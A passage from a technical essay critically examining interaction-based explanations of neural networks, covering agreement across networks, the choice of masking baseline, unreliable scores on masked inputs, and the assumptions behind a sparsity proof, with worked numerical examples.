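Sparsity is good evidence that a network responds to masking in a fairly simple way, but a network can do that without having learned anything like a phrase or an object part. The squared count, applied this time to ten words, is again an example. It has ten single effects of 1 and 45 pair effects of 2, so only 55 of the 1,023 possible AND interactions are present. That is well within the range of 20 to 80 that Li and Zhang reported for trained networks. Each interaction would recur with the same sign in every ten-word input, so the rule would also pass their tests of recurrence and direction. Yet its output doesn't depend on which words the sentence contains. The list of interactions describes the rule's behaviour correctly, but it would be strange to call the 45 pairs concepts.

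### Interactions that several networks share

Chen and colleagues accept much of the sceptical case. They write that universal matching is "still not the ultimate guarantee for the faithfulness" of interactions. They add that an interaction that appears in only one network does not look like a faithful concept, even if the list of interactions is sparse and matches exactly. They propose explaining several networks trained for the same task together and favouring the interactions they all share.

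They do this with a new penalty. If i numbers the networks, the optimizer chooses a split for each network so as to minimize

$$\sum_S \Big(\max_i |I^{(i)}_{\mathrm{and}}(S)|+\max_i |I^{(i)}_{\mathrm{or}}(S)|\Big)+\alpha\sum_i\sum_S\Big(|I^{(i)}_{\mathrm{and}}(S)|+|I^{(i)}_{\mathrm{or}}(S)|\Big).$$

The left-hand part counts only the largest effect that any network has on a given set. If one network has an effect of 3 and another an effect of 2, they add 3 to the penalty when the effects are on the same set and 5 when they are on different sets, so the penalty is lower when the networks agree. Without the right-hand part, the smaller effects would add nothing to the penalty, and the optimizer could add redundant ones. The right-hand part therefore penalizes them too, weighted by a constant α between 0 and 1. When Chen and colleagues raised α, the networks had fewer interactions in common,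 while the lists became only slightly sparser. They also divided each network's split into a part common to all the networks and a private part, and capped the private part at half the average difference in score between the full and the fully masked input.

Chen and colleagues tested the new method on three pairs of networks. These were two sizes of BERT that classify film reviews, the language models LLaMA and OPT-1.3B predicting the next word of a document, and the image networks ResNet-20 and VGG-16 identifying handwritten threes. In each pair, the new method found more shared interactions than the old one. On one film review, the two BERT models shared 25 of their 50 largest interactions under the new method, compared with 16 under the old one. Low-order interactions were more likely to be shared. The gain was smaller for the large language models, which already shared more interactions,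 and Chen and colleagues suggest that small models are worse at discarding patterns they have learned wrongly. They think well-trained networks probably converge on a set of ultimate interactions for each task.

The old method's 16 shared interactions are more informative than the new method's 25, because the old method explains each network separately. Two random sets of 50 from about 2,000 candidates would have about one member in common, so the two BERT models shared far more interactions than chance would predict, at least on this sentence. The rise from 16 to 25 is harder to interpret, since the new penalty favors shared interactions and the common part of the split helps to produce them. The method can't create unlimited overlap, because each network's interactions must still add up to its own scores. A cleaner test would be to extract interactions from two networks jointly and then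 look for them in a third that wasn't used in the extraction.

Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper gives a better sense of how much networks have in common. They split a set of training images in half and trained a VGG-16 network on each half. The two networks shared more than 70 per cent of the interaction effect for single variables, but only about a third at order six. Across all orders, they shared 42.7 per cent of positive effects and 31.6 per cent of negative ones. By Chen and colleagues' standard, more than half of the network's interaction effects would not count as faithful, although they match its outputs as exactly as the rest. Training ran for 256 passes through the data, long enough for the network to over-fit, which probably lowered the figures.

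In the same paper, they compared pairs of language models, including Qwen2.5-7B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model, and again found the most agreement among single variables and pairs of variables. For each prompt, they explained a next word that both models ranked first, so the models already agreed on the output.

The networks' shared task is enough to explain much of this agreement. Any network that scores film reviews accurately has to lower its score when a review contains the word "boring", so two such networks will share that effect however they compute it. Shared training data can also produce shared mistakes. Two networks trained on images of blue birds against red backgrounds would probably both rely on colour, and in a joint extraction this would look like a well-supported pattern.

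Disagreement is a poor sign of unfaithfulness for the same reason. If a network has learned to rely on a watermark in its training photographs, an interaction that involves the watermark correctly describes that network, and a method that favours agreement would tend to understate it. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that such differences matter. It examines the inputs that confuse a network, identified by interactions that do not generalize. The parameters of the network's low layers largely determined which inputs these were, while its architecture and higher layers mattered much less. Networks of similar accuracy can therefore be confused by very different inputs, and explaining why a particular network fails on a particular input requires the interactions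 that other networks lack.

Agreement between networks is a reasonable test of whether an interaction generalizes, the property named in the title of Chen and colleagues' paper, but it is weak evidence about how any one network reaches its output. Deng observes that explanations have no ground truth to check them against, which is largely true for ordinary trained networks. But researchers can build a network that follows a known rule and see whether the method recovers it, or compare the interactions with what happens inside the network.

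### Objections to Shapley values that carry over

The older argument about Shapley values raises the more basic question of whether dividing a score into parts explains anything. The critics below wrote about scores for single input variables, not about Zhang's program. Their objections apply to it by extension, though some are weaker when applied this way.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model that multiplies independent features, each of which averages zero. Every feature's Shapley value is then an equal share of the output, even if one feature is far larger than the others. Interactions describe this model better. If masked features are averaged in the same way, the model has a single AND interaction among all its features, and its effect equals the whole output, which correctly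 shows that no smaller set of features has an effect on its own.

The complaint behind the example still holds, though. Kumar and colleagues object to the axiom of additivity, which makes much less sense for models that don't add up their inputs than for models that do. Universal matching also requires effects to add up, so the list of interactions depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a score starts at 1 and each of ten visible words doubles it. The full sentence scores 1,024, and the AND formula gives each of the 1,023 sets of words an effect of exactly 1, so the effects aren't sparse at all. On a logarithmic scale, each word adds 0.69 and there are no interactions between words. The program's usual choice of log-odds is sensible, but a network with no interactions on that scale could have about a thousand on another.

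Kumar and colleagues also show that Shapley values can change when the analyst counts a copy of a feature separately. Suppose features A and B together raise a score by 6 but neither raises it alone, so each has a Shapley value of 3. If the analyst adds C, an exact copy of B that works just as well in its place, A's value rises to 4 and B and C get 1 each, although the model's predictions are the same as before. The AND interactions also change, from a single effect of 6 for A and B to effects of 6 for A and B, 6 for A and C, and −6 for all three. A careful reader can work out from these effects that B and C are interchangeable, which the Shapley values don't show, but the effects include a negative one for a set of three that no part of the model need contain.

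Another group of critics uses a logical definition of relevance, under which a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that is enough to fix a prediction whatever the other features are. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can be non-zero for an irrelevant feature while being zero for a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. One reason, according to *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), is that the Shapley formula counts every set of features, including some that an explanation ought to exclude.

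The program's formulas also range over every set, so interactions can have the same problem. Suppose an alarm sounds if sensor 1 or sensor 2 is on, and only sensor 1 is on. Sensor 1 alone determines the outcome, so sensor 2 is logically irrelevant. If a masked sensor counts as on half the time, the expected outputs are 0.75 with both masked, 1 with only sensor 1 visible, 0.5 with only sensor 2 visible, and 1 with both visible. The AND interactions are then 0.25 for sensor 1, −0.25 for sensor 2 and 0.25 for the pair, so the irrelevant sensor takes part in two of the three. The program masks with a fixed value instead of an average, and if that value is "off", every interaction involving sensor 2 is zero.

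The negative effect can reasonably be defended. Someone who learns only that sensor 2 is off should think an alarm less likely, and −0.25 measures by how much. The logical critics instead ask which facts guarantee the outcome. Their objection matters most to readers who take a list of effects for a list of reasons that guarantee the output. The program's papers encourage that reading when they describe interactions as a network's "inference logic".

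Finally, Kumar and colleagues draw on social-science research to argue that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen. With Shapley values, the implicit contrast is often the model's average prediction, which may correspond to no real case. In Zhang's program, it is the fully masked input. People may also want to know what to change, and a Shapley value can mislead them. If a model computes $2-(x-1)^2$ and x averages zero with a variance of 1, a person with x = 1 has a Shapley value of 2. The positive value suggests that a higher x would help, but the score is already at its maximum. Interactions don't show the effect of replacing one word with another either, because they compare a word only with its masked version. In the robbery case, only a separate test with other occupations could show what would change the verdict.

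## How the choice of baseline changes the explanation

Interactions depend on the baseline values that replace masked variables. Shapley and Harsanyi wrote their formulas for games, in which a player can stay out of a coalition. A pixel can't be left out of a photograph in the same way, because it always has some colour, even if that colour is black. Removing a word from a sentence moves the words after it and can reverse the sentence's meaning, as removing "not" does. The user therefore has to decide what counts as absence, and a different decision can give a different explanation of the same network on the same input.

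### One product, several explanations

Suppose a model computes $f=x_1x_2$ and the input is (2, 3), so the output is 6. With a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 0 unless both variables are visible, so the only interaction is between the pair, with an effect of 6. With a baseline of (1, 1), the output is 1 when both variables are masked, 2 when only $x_1$ is visible, and 3 when only $x_2$ is visible. The individual effects are then 1 and 2, and the pair's effect is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2.

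For any baseline $(b_1,b_2)$, the AND formula gives

$$I(12)=x_1x_2-x_1b_2-b_1x_2+b_1b_2=(x_1-b_1)(x_2-b_2),$$

with single effects of $b_2(x_1-b_1)$ and $b_1(x_2-b_2)$.

| Baseline | Fully masked score | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | −1 | 6 | −2 |

Every row adds up to 6, so universal matching gives no reason to prefer one row over another. Yet depending on the row, the pair's interaction makes up the whole explanation, is zero, or is negative. Shapley values have the same problem, since variable 1 gets 3 in the top row and −2 in the bottom row.

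If a model only adds up the separate effects of its variables, the interaction between two variables is zero under every baseline. But a zero under one baseline doesn't show that the model is additive, because the interaction is also zero when either variable equals its baseline value.

### The usual stand-ins

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that many implementations use zero as the default baseline, and objects that this confuses being important with being different from zero. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee give a medical example in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), which discusses integrated gradients, a method that adds up a network's sensitivity to each input feature along a path from the baseline to the input. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero, a patient at that level would get an importance score of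 zero for blood sugar. Similarly, with a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no importance. The objection also applies to Zhang's program, because masking an already black region with black changes nothing, so every interaction that includes the region is zero.

The mean is less extreme but can still be atypical. If a table records marriage as 0 or 1 and the mean is 0.7, no one in the table has that value. Blurring an image removes fine detail and keeps coarse shapes and colours, so the explanation gives more weight to fine detail. Random noise has no fixed colour, but some of its pixels will match the image by chance. Averaging over many noise images reduces the effect of these matches, though Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the user must then choose a distribution instead of a value.

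Another option is to fill the gap with values from real data, chosen either at random or to fit the visible parts. This changes the question from how the model responds to a set value to what we can infer about the rest from the visible parts. Enouen and Liu (2026), in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability*, trace many unnecessary debates to confusion between explanations that are true to the model and those that are true to the data.

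Some language models, such as BERT, have a mask token because they were trained to guess hidden words. This token is the nearest thing to a natural absence in text, although it still indicates that a word belongs there. Many models that generate text have no such token. For image transformers, Covert et al. (2023), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, block the network's attention to the hidden patches, so no stand-in colour is needed.

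*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) treats the baseline as a neutral input on the decision boundary, where the network favours neither class. The requirement is clear, but many inputs can meet it. If the boundary in the product example is a score of 1, both (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) qualify, but the pair's interaction effect is 2 with the first baseline and 0 with the second.

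### How much explanations shift in practice

Most studies of baseline sensitivity concern scores for single variables rather than the program's interactions. They are relevant because Shapley values and, by the group's account, integrated gradients can be derived from interactions. Sundararajan and Najmi's *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020) is an early example. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), Ren, Zhou and colleagues list it among several studies that compared the influence of baselines without giving a principle for choosing one.

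*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured how the choice of baseline affected the scores of three attribution methods on 500 photographs. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The other two methods varied less, but each of the three did best with a different baseline.

*MambaLIFT* (2026), which explains an image network called VMamba, reports the result most similar to the program's situation. On 1,000 images, the scores added up to the change in output under every baseline, but the maps differed substantially between baselines.

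*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) provides some evidence that changing the baseline can have little effect. With plain-colour baselines on two image networks, four quality scores stayed within 4 per cent of their mean, and two scores for locating the object stayed within 8.4 per cent. Uniform noise was less predictable, reducing one of the location scores by 31 per cent on one network but giving the best result on the other. Similar quality scores also don't guarantee similar explanations, since two different maps can score equally well.

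Tests of explanation methods often need a baseline themselves, because they mask the parts that an explanation ranks as important and measure the change in output. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods on such tests depends heavily on which baseline is used. These tests are therefore not a neutral way to pick a baseline.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) studies the Lorenz-63 system, three equations with chaotic behaviour. It concludes that nobody can interpret an attribution map without knowing its baseline, because an "important" variable may be the one that differs most from its baseline value. In the product example, that difference is a multiplicative factor in the pair's effect.

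### Learning the baseline

Ren and colleagues proposed a principle for the choice in their 2021 paper, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2023. Masking a variable should remove every interaction that includes it and create no new ones. Suppose a bird's forehead, eyes and beak jointly raise the score. If the baseline only blurs the forehead, part of the joint effect survives, and the method wrongly credits it to the eyes and beak. If it paints all three parts black, the black shape may trigger a new effect. They therefore define the best baseline as the one that leaves the fewest salient interactions:

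$$b^*=\arg\min_b\sum_x\big|\{S\subseteq N: |I(S\mid x,b)|>\tau\}\big|.$$

Here τ is the threshold for a salient interaction, and the sum runs over a set of inputs.

The mathematical argument starts from a product of shifted variables, such as $w(x_1-2)(x_2-3)$, which equals $w$ at the input (3, 4). With a baseline of (2, 3), the interaction between the two variables accounts for the whole value, and each variable has a Shapley value of $w/2$. With a baseline of (1, 1), the score with both variables masked is $2w$, the individual effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $-4w$ and $-3w$, and their interaction effect is $6w$. The Shapley values become $-w$ and 0. In general, $m$ wrong baseline values can turn a single interaction into as many as $2^m$.

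Counting salient interactions takes exponential time, so Ren and colleagues instead penalize the total size of low-order interactions, because wrong baseline values create extra interactions of lower order in a product like this one. They approximate this penalty by penalizing the change in score when one variable joins a small set of others. The set contains up to a fifth of the variables for images and up to half for tables.

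They compared baselines by masking random parts of 20 images from each of two datasets. Each baseline's score, where lower is better, is the interaction strength left in the masked images minus the strength found in white noise, all divided by the strength in the original images.

| Baseline | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
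| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values that fit the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned baseline had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained to reduce nearly the same quantity that the comparison measures. The results for the other baselines are more informative. The mean baseline did far better than the zero baseline on digits but worse on photographs, so neither is a safe default for computing interactions.

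Ren and colleagues also tested learned baseline values against known answers. They generated 100 functions of variables that are either 0 or 1 and counted a learned value as correct if it fell within 0.5 of the true one. Accuracy was 98 to 99 per cent, whether learning started from 0, 0.5 or 1. However, in the 20 functions printed as examples in the paper, the true baseline value is 0 for 187 of 217 variables, so always answering 0 would be correct 86 per cent of the time. In a harder test on ten functions from earlier work by other researchers, the learned values were correct 87 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for always answering 0.

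On another set of formulas, the learned baselines gave the correct Shapley value for every variable, while the zero baseline did so for 83 per cent of variables and the mean baseline for 73 per cent. The gap was smaller on a decision tree for handwritten digits, where the learned baseline scored 96.8 per cent and the alternatives about 93 per cent.

### Is the argument circular?

If researchers choose the baseline that gives the shortest list of interactions, the short list isn't independent evidence that the interactions are real. The tests with known answers don't fully avoid this problem, because Ren and colleagues set the "true" baselines by the same rule. According to their appendix, a baseline should activate as few salient patterns as possible.

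One of their formulas contains the term $1.5x_3(x_4-1)$. They note that it could also be written as $1.5x_3x_4-1.5x_3$, which has two patterns instead of one, and choose the shorter form by Occam's razor. This makes 1 the true baseline for $x_4$, so the correct Shapley values are both 0 when both variables equal 1. With a baseline of 0 for both variables, the values would be −0.75 for $x_3$ and 0.75 for $x_4$. Both answers describe the same function, so the test can show that the optimizer finds the shortest description, but not that $x_4=1$ means absence.

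The harder test also left out 31 of the 92 variables. Some had no interactions, and others belonged to several patterns that needed different baselines. In a real network, a word or an image patch will often belong to several patterns, so the test did not cover a case the method has to handle in practice.

Ren and colleagues have some evidence that inputs with little information trigger few interactions. In one comparison, the average interaction strength was 5.53 in a normal image and 0.23 in white noise. But the baseline that produces the fewest interactions doesn't necessarily contain the least information. If a user fits a baseline to a single input, setting it equal to that input gives the shortest possible list of interactions, because masking then changes nothing and every interaction is zero.

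A baseline shared by many inputs rules out this solution, but the paper also allows a separate baseline for each input. In one experiment, Ren and colleagues started from digits altered to fool a network. The learned baseline ended up close to the original digit, at a distance of 0.43 compared with 2.33 for the altered one. They present this as a way to remove the attack, but a baseline that still looks like the digit represents absence poorly.

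The charge of circularity doesn't apply to all the evidence, though. Li and Zhang's 2023 tests found sparse interactions without a learned baseline, so sparsity doesn't depend on learning one. They also tested recurrence and direction, which aren't part of the baseline objective. The charge is strongest against a particular list of interactions computed with a learned baseline, especially when the user cites the list's shortness as evidence that it is correct.

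For a fairer test, researchers could learn the baseline on some inputs and measure sparsity on others. They could also train a network on data in which one value means "missing", such as a code for an unanswered survey question, and check whether the method recovers that value.

### The baseline in the language-model papers

The program's 2026 papers on language models mask a word by replacing its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. According to *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*, the earlier version of the legal study, the replacement values came from the 2023 training method. In the fine-tuning study, Zhang and colleagues follow the legal study in setting these values.

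In models of this size, an embedding usually has several thousand numbers, whereas ten phrases give only 1,024 scores. Optimizing an embedding therefore allows much more freedom than optimizing one number per variable. How much this weakens the evidence from sparsity depends on whether the vector was fitted to the same prompts it helps to explain.

The choice of baseline also makes comparisons between models harder to interpret. In the fine-tuning study, each model has its own embeddings and needs its own baseline. Some of the difference between two models' interactions could come from their baselines, just as the interactions of $x_1x_2$ change when its baseline does.

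The learned baseline also matters for claims about interaction order. Its training objective penalizes low-order interactions, which the group elsewhere treats as more reliable than high-order ones. In the legal study, most of the interaction strength was still in low orders. The baseline is unlikely to have produced this result, since its training works against it.

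## Masked inputs that the network was never trained on

Whichever baseline the user picks, only one of the $2^n$ scores behind an explanation comes from the original input. With ten variables, the other 1,023 come from masked inputs, which may be unlike anything the network saw in training. Training does not ensure that a network responds sensibly to such out-of-distribution inputs. The interactions may therefore describe how the network reacts to strange inputs and tell the user little about how it handles ordinary ones.

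A single odd score can change many interactions. In the three-word example used to introduce the method, word 3 never changed the score, so every interaction that included it was zero. Suppose the network returns 2 instead of 0 when only word 3 is visible. The AND formula then gives word 3 an effect of 2, its pairs with words 1 and 2 effects of −2 each, and the triple an effect of 2. Each of these is as large in magnitude as the joint effect of words 1 and 2. The four effects cancel on the full sentence and universal matching still holds, but all seven possible interactions are now non-zero instead of three.

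An error in the score for a set T of visible variables changes the AND interaction of every set that contains T. With ten variables, an error in the score for one visible variable changes 512 AND interactions, and an error in the score for the fully masked input changes all 1,023. An error in the score for an input with k visible variables changes only $2^k$ OR interactions, so an optimizer that can use both kinds of interaction can confine one such error to at most 32 interactions.

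Isolated errors probably matter less, because they tend to make the list of interactions longer and messier, while a consistent reaction to masking can leave it short. If masking any patch lowers the score by 0.5, regardless of what the patch shows, each patch has an effect of 0.5 and there are no other interactions. If the first masked patch lowers the score by 2 and masking more patches changes nothing, the whole explanation is one interaction of 2 among all the patches. Like the squared count of visible words, either list could pass Li and Zhang's tests of recurrence and direction.

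### How networks react to missing parts

The experiments that measured this problem involved other explanation methods, so they bear on Zhang's program by extension. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed 16 × 16 pixel patches from ImageNet photographs. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. A vision transformer receives an image as a set of separate patches, so they left the removed patches out of its input.

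When half the image was blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, most of them had little to do with the picture. The transformer's prediction often stayed the same, and when it changed, it was usually to a related class. Jain and colleagues call the distortion in the ResNet "missingness bias".

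They also tested LIME, which masks random groups of image regions and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. They ran it with eight mask colours. On the ResNet, the regions that LIME ranked highest agreed barely more across mask colours than random choices would. Removing those regions changed the ResNet's answers no faster than removing random ones.

Zhang and colleagues' 2026 setup uses milder masking for images. Only 176 of its 1,024 inputs hide more than a quarter of the image, and it masks blocks of an early layer instead of pixels, so the ResNet figures don't apply directly. However, those blocks are the most active ones, and the program's papers don't establish whether masking them causes a similar drift.

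Tables of data have a related problem when variables are correlated. A common way to measure a variable's importance is to shuffle its column and see how much worse the model predicts, but shuffling can create impossible cases, such as pregnant men. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019; journal version with Zhou, 2021) tested this on data generated by a known rule, a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise. The first five variables had a weight of 1, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. Hooker and Mentch gave the first two variables a correlation of 0.9, drew 2,000 cases, trained several kinds of model, and repeated this 50 times.

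Random forests, which average many decision trees, and small neural networks ranked the two correlated variables above three others of equal weight, and often above a variable with a weight of 1.2. Without the correlation, their rankings were correct. Hooker and Mentch attribute the errors to extrapolation, since shuffling moves cases into regions with almost no training data, where a forest relies on distant examples and a neural network's predictions vary widely between training runs. A linear model ranked the variables correctly with and without the correlation because the true rule was linear everywhere.

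Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* and got a less uniform result. The forest again exaggerated the importance of the two correlated variables, but the neural network, which explained about 99 per cent of the variation in new data, gave them roughly the same importance as when they were independent.

They then tested three models on a standard set of Boston house values, which average about 22.5. The most accurate on new data was a linear regression with pairwise interaction terms, but for a house with a predicted value of 6.0, it gave the tax variable a Shapley value of 448. The calculation had used unrealistic combinations of variables, and for one of them the regression predicted a value of about −1,000. A neural network and a random forest were little affected overall, although shuffling roughly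 quadrupled the importance of one variable in the network. Accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore poor evidence that a model will make sensible predictions on masked ones.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions. They replaced up to 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS" and measured how far the frequencies of the model's answers shifted, with 0 meaning no shift. Even after fine-tuning on masked questions, the shift was 0.17 on one set and 0.15 on the other. An image network for brain scans had a shift of only 0.0007 after similar training.

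These figures show that masking can distort a language model's answers even when the model was trained on masked text. They are harder to apply to the program's experiments. A model may default to one answer letter when masking makes a multiple-choice question unintelligible, but the program usually scores a particular next word and masks about ten words or phrases, leaving the rest of the prompt visible.

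### Breaking correlations or respecting them

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that for Shapley values it is a mistake to fill the gaps with realistic content, though this is an obvious response. They distinguish conditional removal, which draws only missing values that fit the visible ones, from interventional removal, which draws missing values from the data without regard to the visible ones.

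Their example is a model that returns its first input and ignores its second. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 half the time. When both are 1, either input reveals the other under conditional removal, so the expected score is 1 if at least one is visible and 0.5 if neither is. The ignored input gets a Shapley value of 0.25. The program's AND formula, applied to the same scores, gives 0.5 to each input and −0.5 to the pair, so an interaction appears in a model that reads only one variable. Under interventional removal, the second input has no effect.

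Janzing and colleagues justify this by distinguishing a feature of the world from the number fed into the model. An experimenter can set that number directly, which breaks its usual relationship to the other inputs. On this view, masking is a causal experiment on the model, so unrealistic combinations of inputs are not a problem. Their numerical tests favour interventional removal, but they used only linear functions. A linear function follows the same rule far from the data as near it, so the tests could not reveal the problem that Hooker and Mentch had described. Enouen and Liu cite the paper as an example of causal reasoning that rests on unrealistic assumptions.

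Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditional removal. They built a dataset of 10,000 cases with 20 variables that normally agree, apart from some noise. In 1 per cent of cases, the first five variables disagreed with the rest, and a model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five variables the highest Shapley values. Interventional removal failed to do this for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, because mixing values from different cases created new outliers. Conditional removal made far fewer errors.

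In their other main experiment, they trained a network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on sex. The original and fine-tuned networks agreed on 98.5 per cent of people. With interventional removal, the importance of sex fell to zero in the fine-tuned network, while conditional removal produced similar explanations for both networks.

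Frye and colleagues regard the zero as a failure because it could let a biased model pass an audit. But if the second network no longer responds to the recorded sex and infers sex from other variables, zero is the correct answer to Janzing's question about which inputs the network uses. An auditor checking whether decisions carry information about sex needs conditional removal, while an engineer who wants to know what happens when only that entry changes needs an intervention.

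Zhang's method intervenes on the input, because the baseline values it gives masked variables don't depend on the visible ones. This suits the aim of finding what a network encodes. Conditional filling could also erase the patterns that the researchers are looking for. If a user masks "easy" in "sit down and take it easy", a good text generator will often put "easy" back, and much of the phrase's joint effect will disappear. But intervening can produce unnatural inputs, so researchers need some other reason to trust the network's scores on them.

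### Remedies and what they cost

| Approach | What the scores measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Values drawn from the data regardless of context | The model's average response when someone sets the visible inputs by hand | Impossible combinations, and many runs for each masked input |
| Values that fit the visible parts | What the visible parts imply about the output | A second model, and credit for variables that the first one ignores |
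| Leaving patches out | The response to the visible patches alone | Only some network designs allow it |
| Training with masks | The behaviour of the retrained network | Training time, and an explanation of a changed network |
| Correcting the outputs | The original scores after an adjustment for masking | Sample outputs to fit the correction, and a risk of removing real effects |

Frye and colleagues built two versions of conditional removal. The first generates plausible values for the hidden parts and can serve any model trained on the same data. The second trains a network to predict a model's average output directly from the visible parts, so a new network must be trained for each model. The second version was more accurate and needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model. On handwritten digits, its squared error was 0.012, compared with 0.026 for generated values and 0.045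 for interventional removal. The error measures how well each method predicts the original output from the visible parts. Conditional removal is designed to make that prediction, so the comparison can't settle the dispute with Janzing.

When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half the patches removed at random, its answers became much more stable, and LIME's explanations of it passed the removal test they had failed before. The transformer needed no such training. But built-in support for missing values isn't always enough. Sridhar and colleagues found that XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method, could become more biased when they used its support for blank entries.

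Their own remedy takes much less computation than retraining. It leaves the model unchanged and fits a linear adjustment to its output scores, so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals more often. The adjustment consistently reduced the bias, often by more than retraining did. But it can overcorrect, because a model should change its answer when the mask covers the evidence.

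The adjustment's benefit for interactions depends on which version is used. If a two-class network has a single output score, one linear adjustment multiplies every interaction by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate adjustment for each amount of masking, which could change the interactions much more. It could also introduce new interactions, because the adjusted score would depend directly on how many variables are visible.

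### When a network should cope with occlusion

Ren and colleagues defend the program's use of masked inputs in their sparsity paper. They argue that real applications often involve partly hidden objects, and that a well-trained network should become more confident as more of the input becomes visible. They tested this on 1,000 sentences with three language models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, masking up to ten words in each sentence. The average score rose steadily as words became visible in 84.5 to 89.9 per cent of sentences, depending on the model. They attribute the exceptions to the difficulty of training language models fully on such varied sentences.

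A rising average is weak evidence that the masked inputs are harmless. The ResNet that answered "crossword puzzle" would probably also produce a rising average, since it kept its original answer more often when fewer patches were black. Each average also covers up to 252 masked inputs, so it can hide unusual scores that are still used individually to compute the interactions.

The reply is most convincing for networks whose inputs have missing parts in training or in use. Street cameras record cars partly hidden behind other cars, and 3D scanners often miss the far side of an object. A black patch on a handwritten digit looks like a break in the stroke because the background is also black. BERT was pre-trained on text with mask tokens, but that training hid only about 15 per cent of the tokens, and fine-tuning usually hides none.

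This argument is less convincing for models that learned to generate text from complete sentences. Their training data probably included redactions and blanks, but as ordinary characters rather than the specially chosen vectors used in Zhang's program. Occlusion also barely applies to some tabular data. For example, a tic-tac-toe endgame is no longer an endgame when half its squares are masked.

Natural occlusion also hides less than the program's formula requires. A parked van hides one side of a car, while the formula needs a score for every combination of hidden parts. With ten variables, 638 of the 1,024 inputs hide at least half of them. A network can therefore handle the occlusion it encounters in use and still give unreliable scores on many of the inputs used to compute its explanation. Users could test for this by masking parts that don't matter, such as patches of empty background,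 and checking whether the score changes.

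## What the sparsity proof assumes and whether real networks meet it

Universal matching holds whether a network has ten salient interactions or a thousand, so the group needed a separate argument for why the number should be small. In a paper at ICLR 2024, Ren and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of salient interactions under three assumptions about how a network responds to masking, then checked the assumptions on language models. Two of the assumptions held for most of the sentences they tried. But sparsity doesn't follow from those two without the third, that there are no interactions among many variables, and a test with ten words can hardly check it.

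### The assumptions

Let $u(S)=v(x_S)-v(x_\emptyset)$ be the change in the output score when the variables in $S$ become visible, and let $\bar u^{(m)}$ be the average of $u(S)$ over all sets of $m$ variables. With ten variables, $\bar u^{(5)}$ is an average over 252 masked inputs.

The first assumption is that interactions stop at some order M, which is smaller than n:

$$I(S)=0\quad\text{whenever }|S|\ge M+1.$$

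The second, monotonicity, is that the average score never falls as more variables become visible:

$$\bar u^{(m')}\le\bar u^{(m)}\quad\text{for all }m'\le m.$$

The third limits how much of the average score masking can destroy. For some positive constant p,

$$\bar u^{(m')}\ge\Big(\frac{m'}{m}\Big)^{p}\,\bar u^{(m)}\quad\text{for all }m'\le m.$$

A small p means that the network is robust to masking. With half of the variables masked, the guaranteed minimum is 50 per cent of the full change in score for p = 1, 35 per cent for p = 1.5, and 0.1 per cent for p = 10.

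Ren and colleagues also give a stronger version of the first assumption, in which all the network's derivatives above order M are zero. An interaction of order k is a sum of Taylor terms that each involve all k variables, so it is zero if all derivatives of order k or higher are zero. However, a smooth function that meets this stronger assumption is a polynomial, and language models aren't polynomials. Ren and colleagues need only the weaker version for their proof, but in the abstract they use the stronger one and call the conditions "quite common".

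### From average scores to a count

An example from the paper's appendix illustrates the proof. Five variables can each be 1 (visible) or 0 (masked), and the score is $x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_2+x_3$. This score has five interactions, each with an effect of 1: two single variables, two pairs and one triple. If $A^{(k)}$ is the sum of all order-k effects, then $A^{(1)}=2$, $A^{(2)}=2$ and $A^{(3)}=1$.

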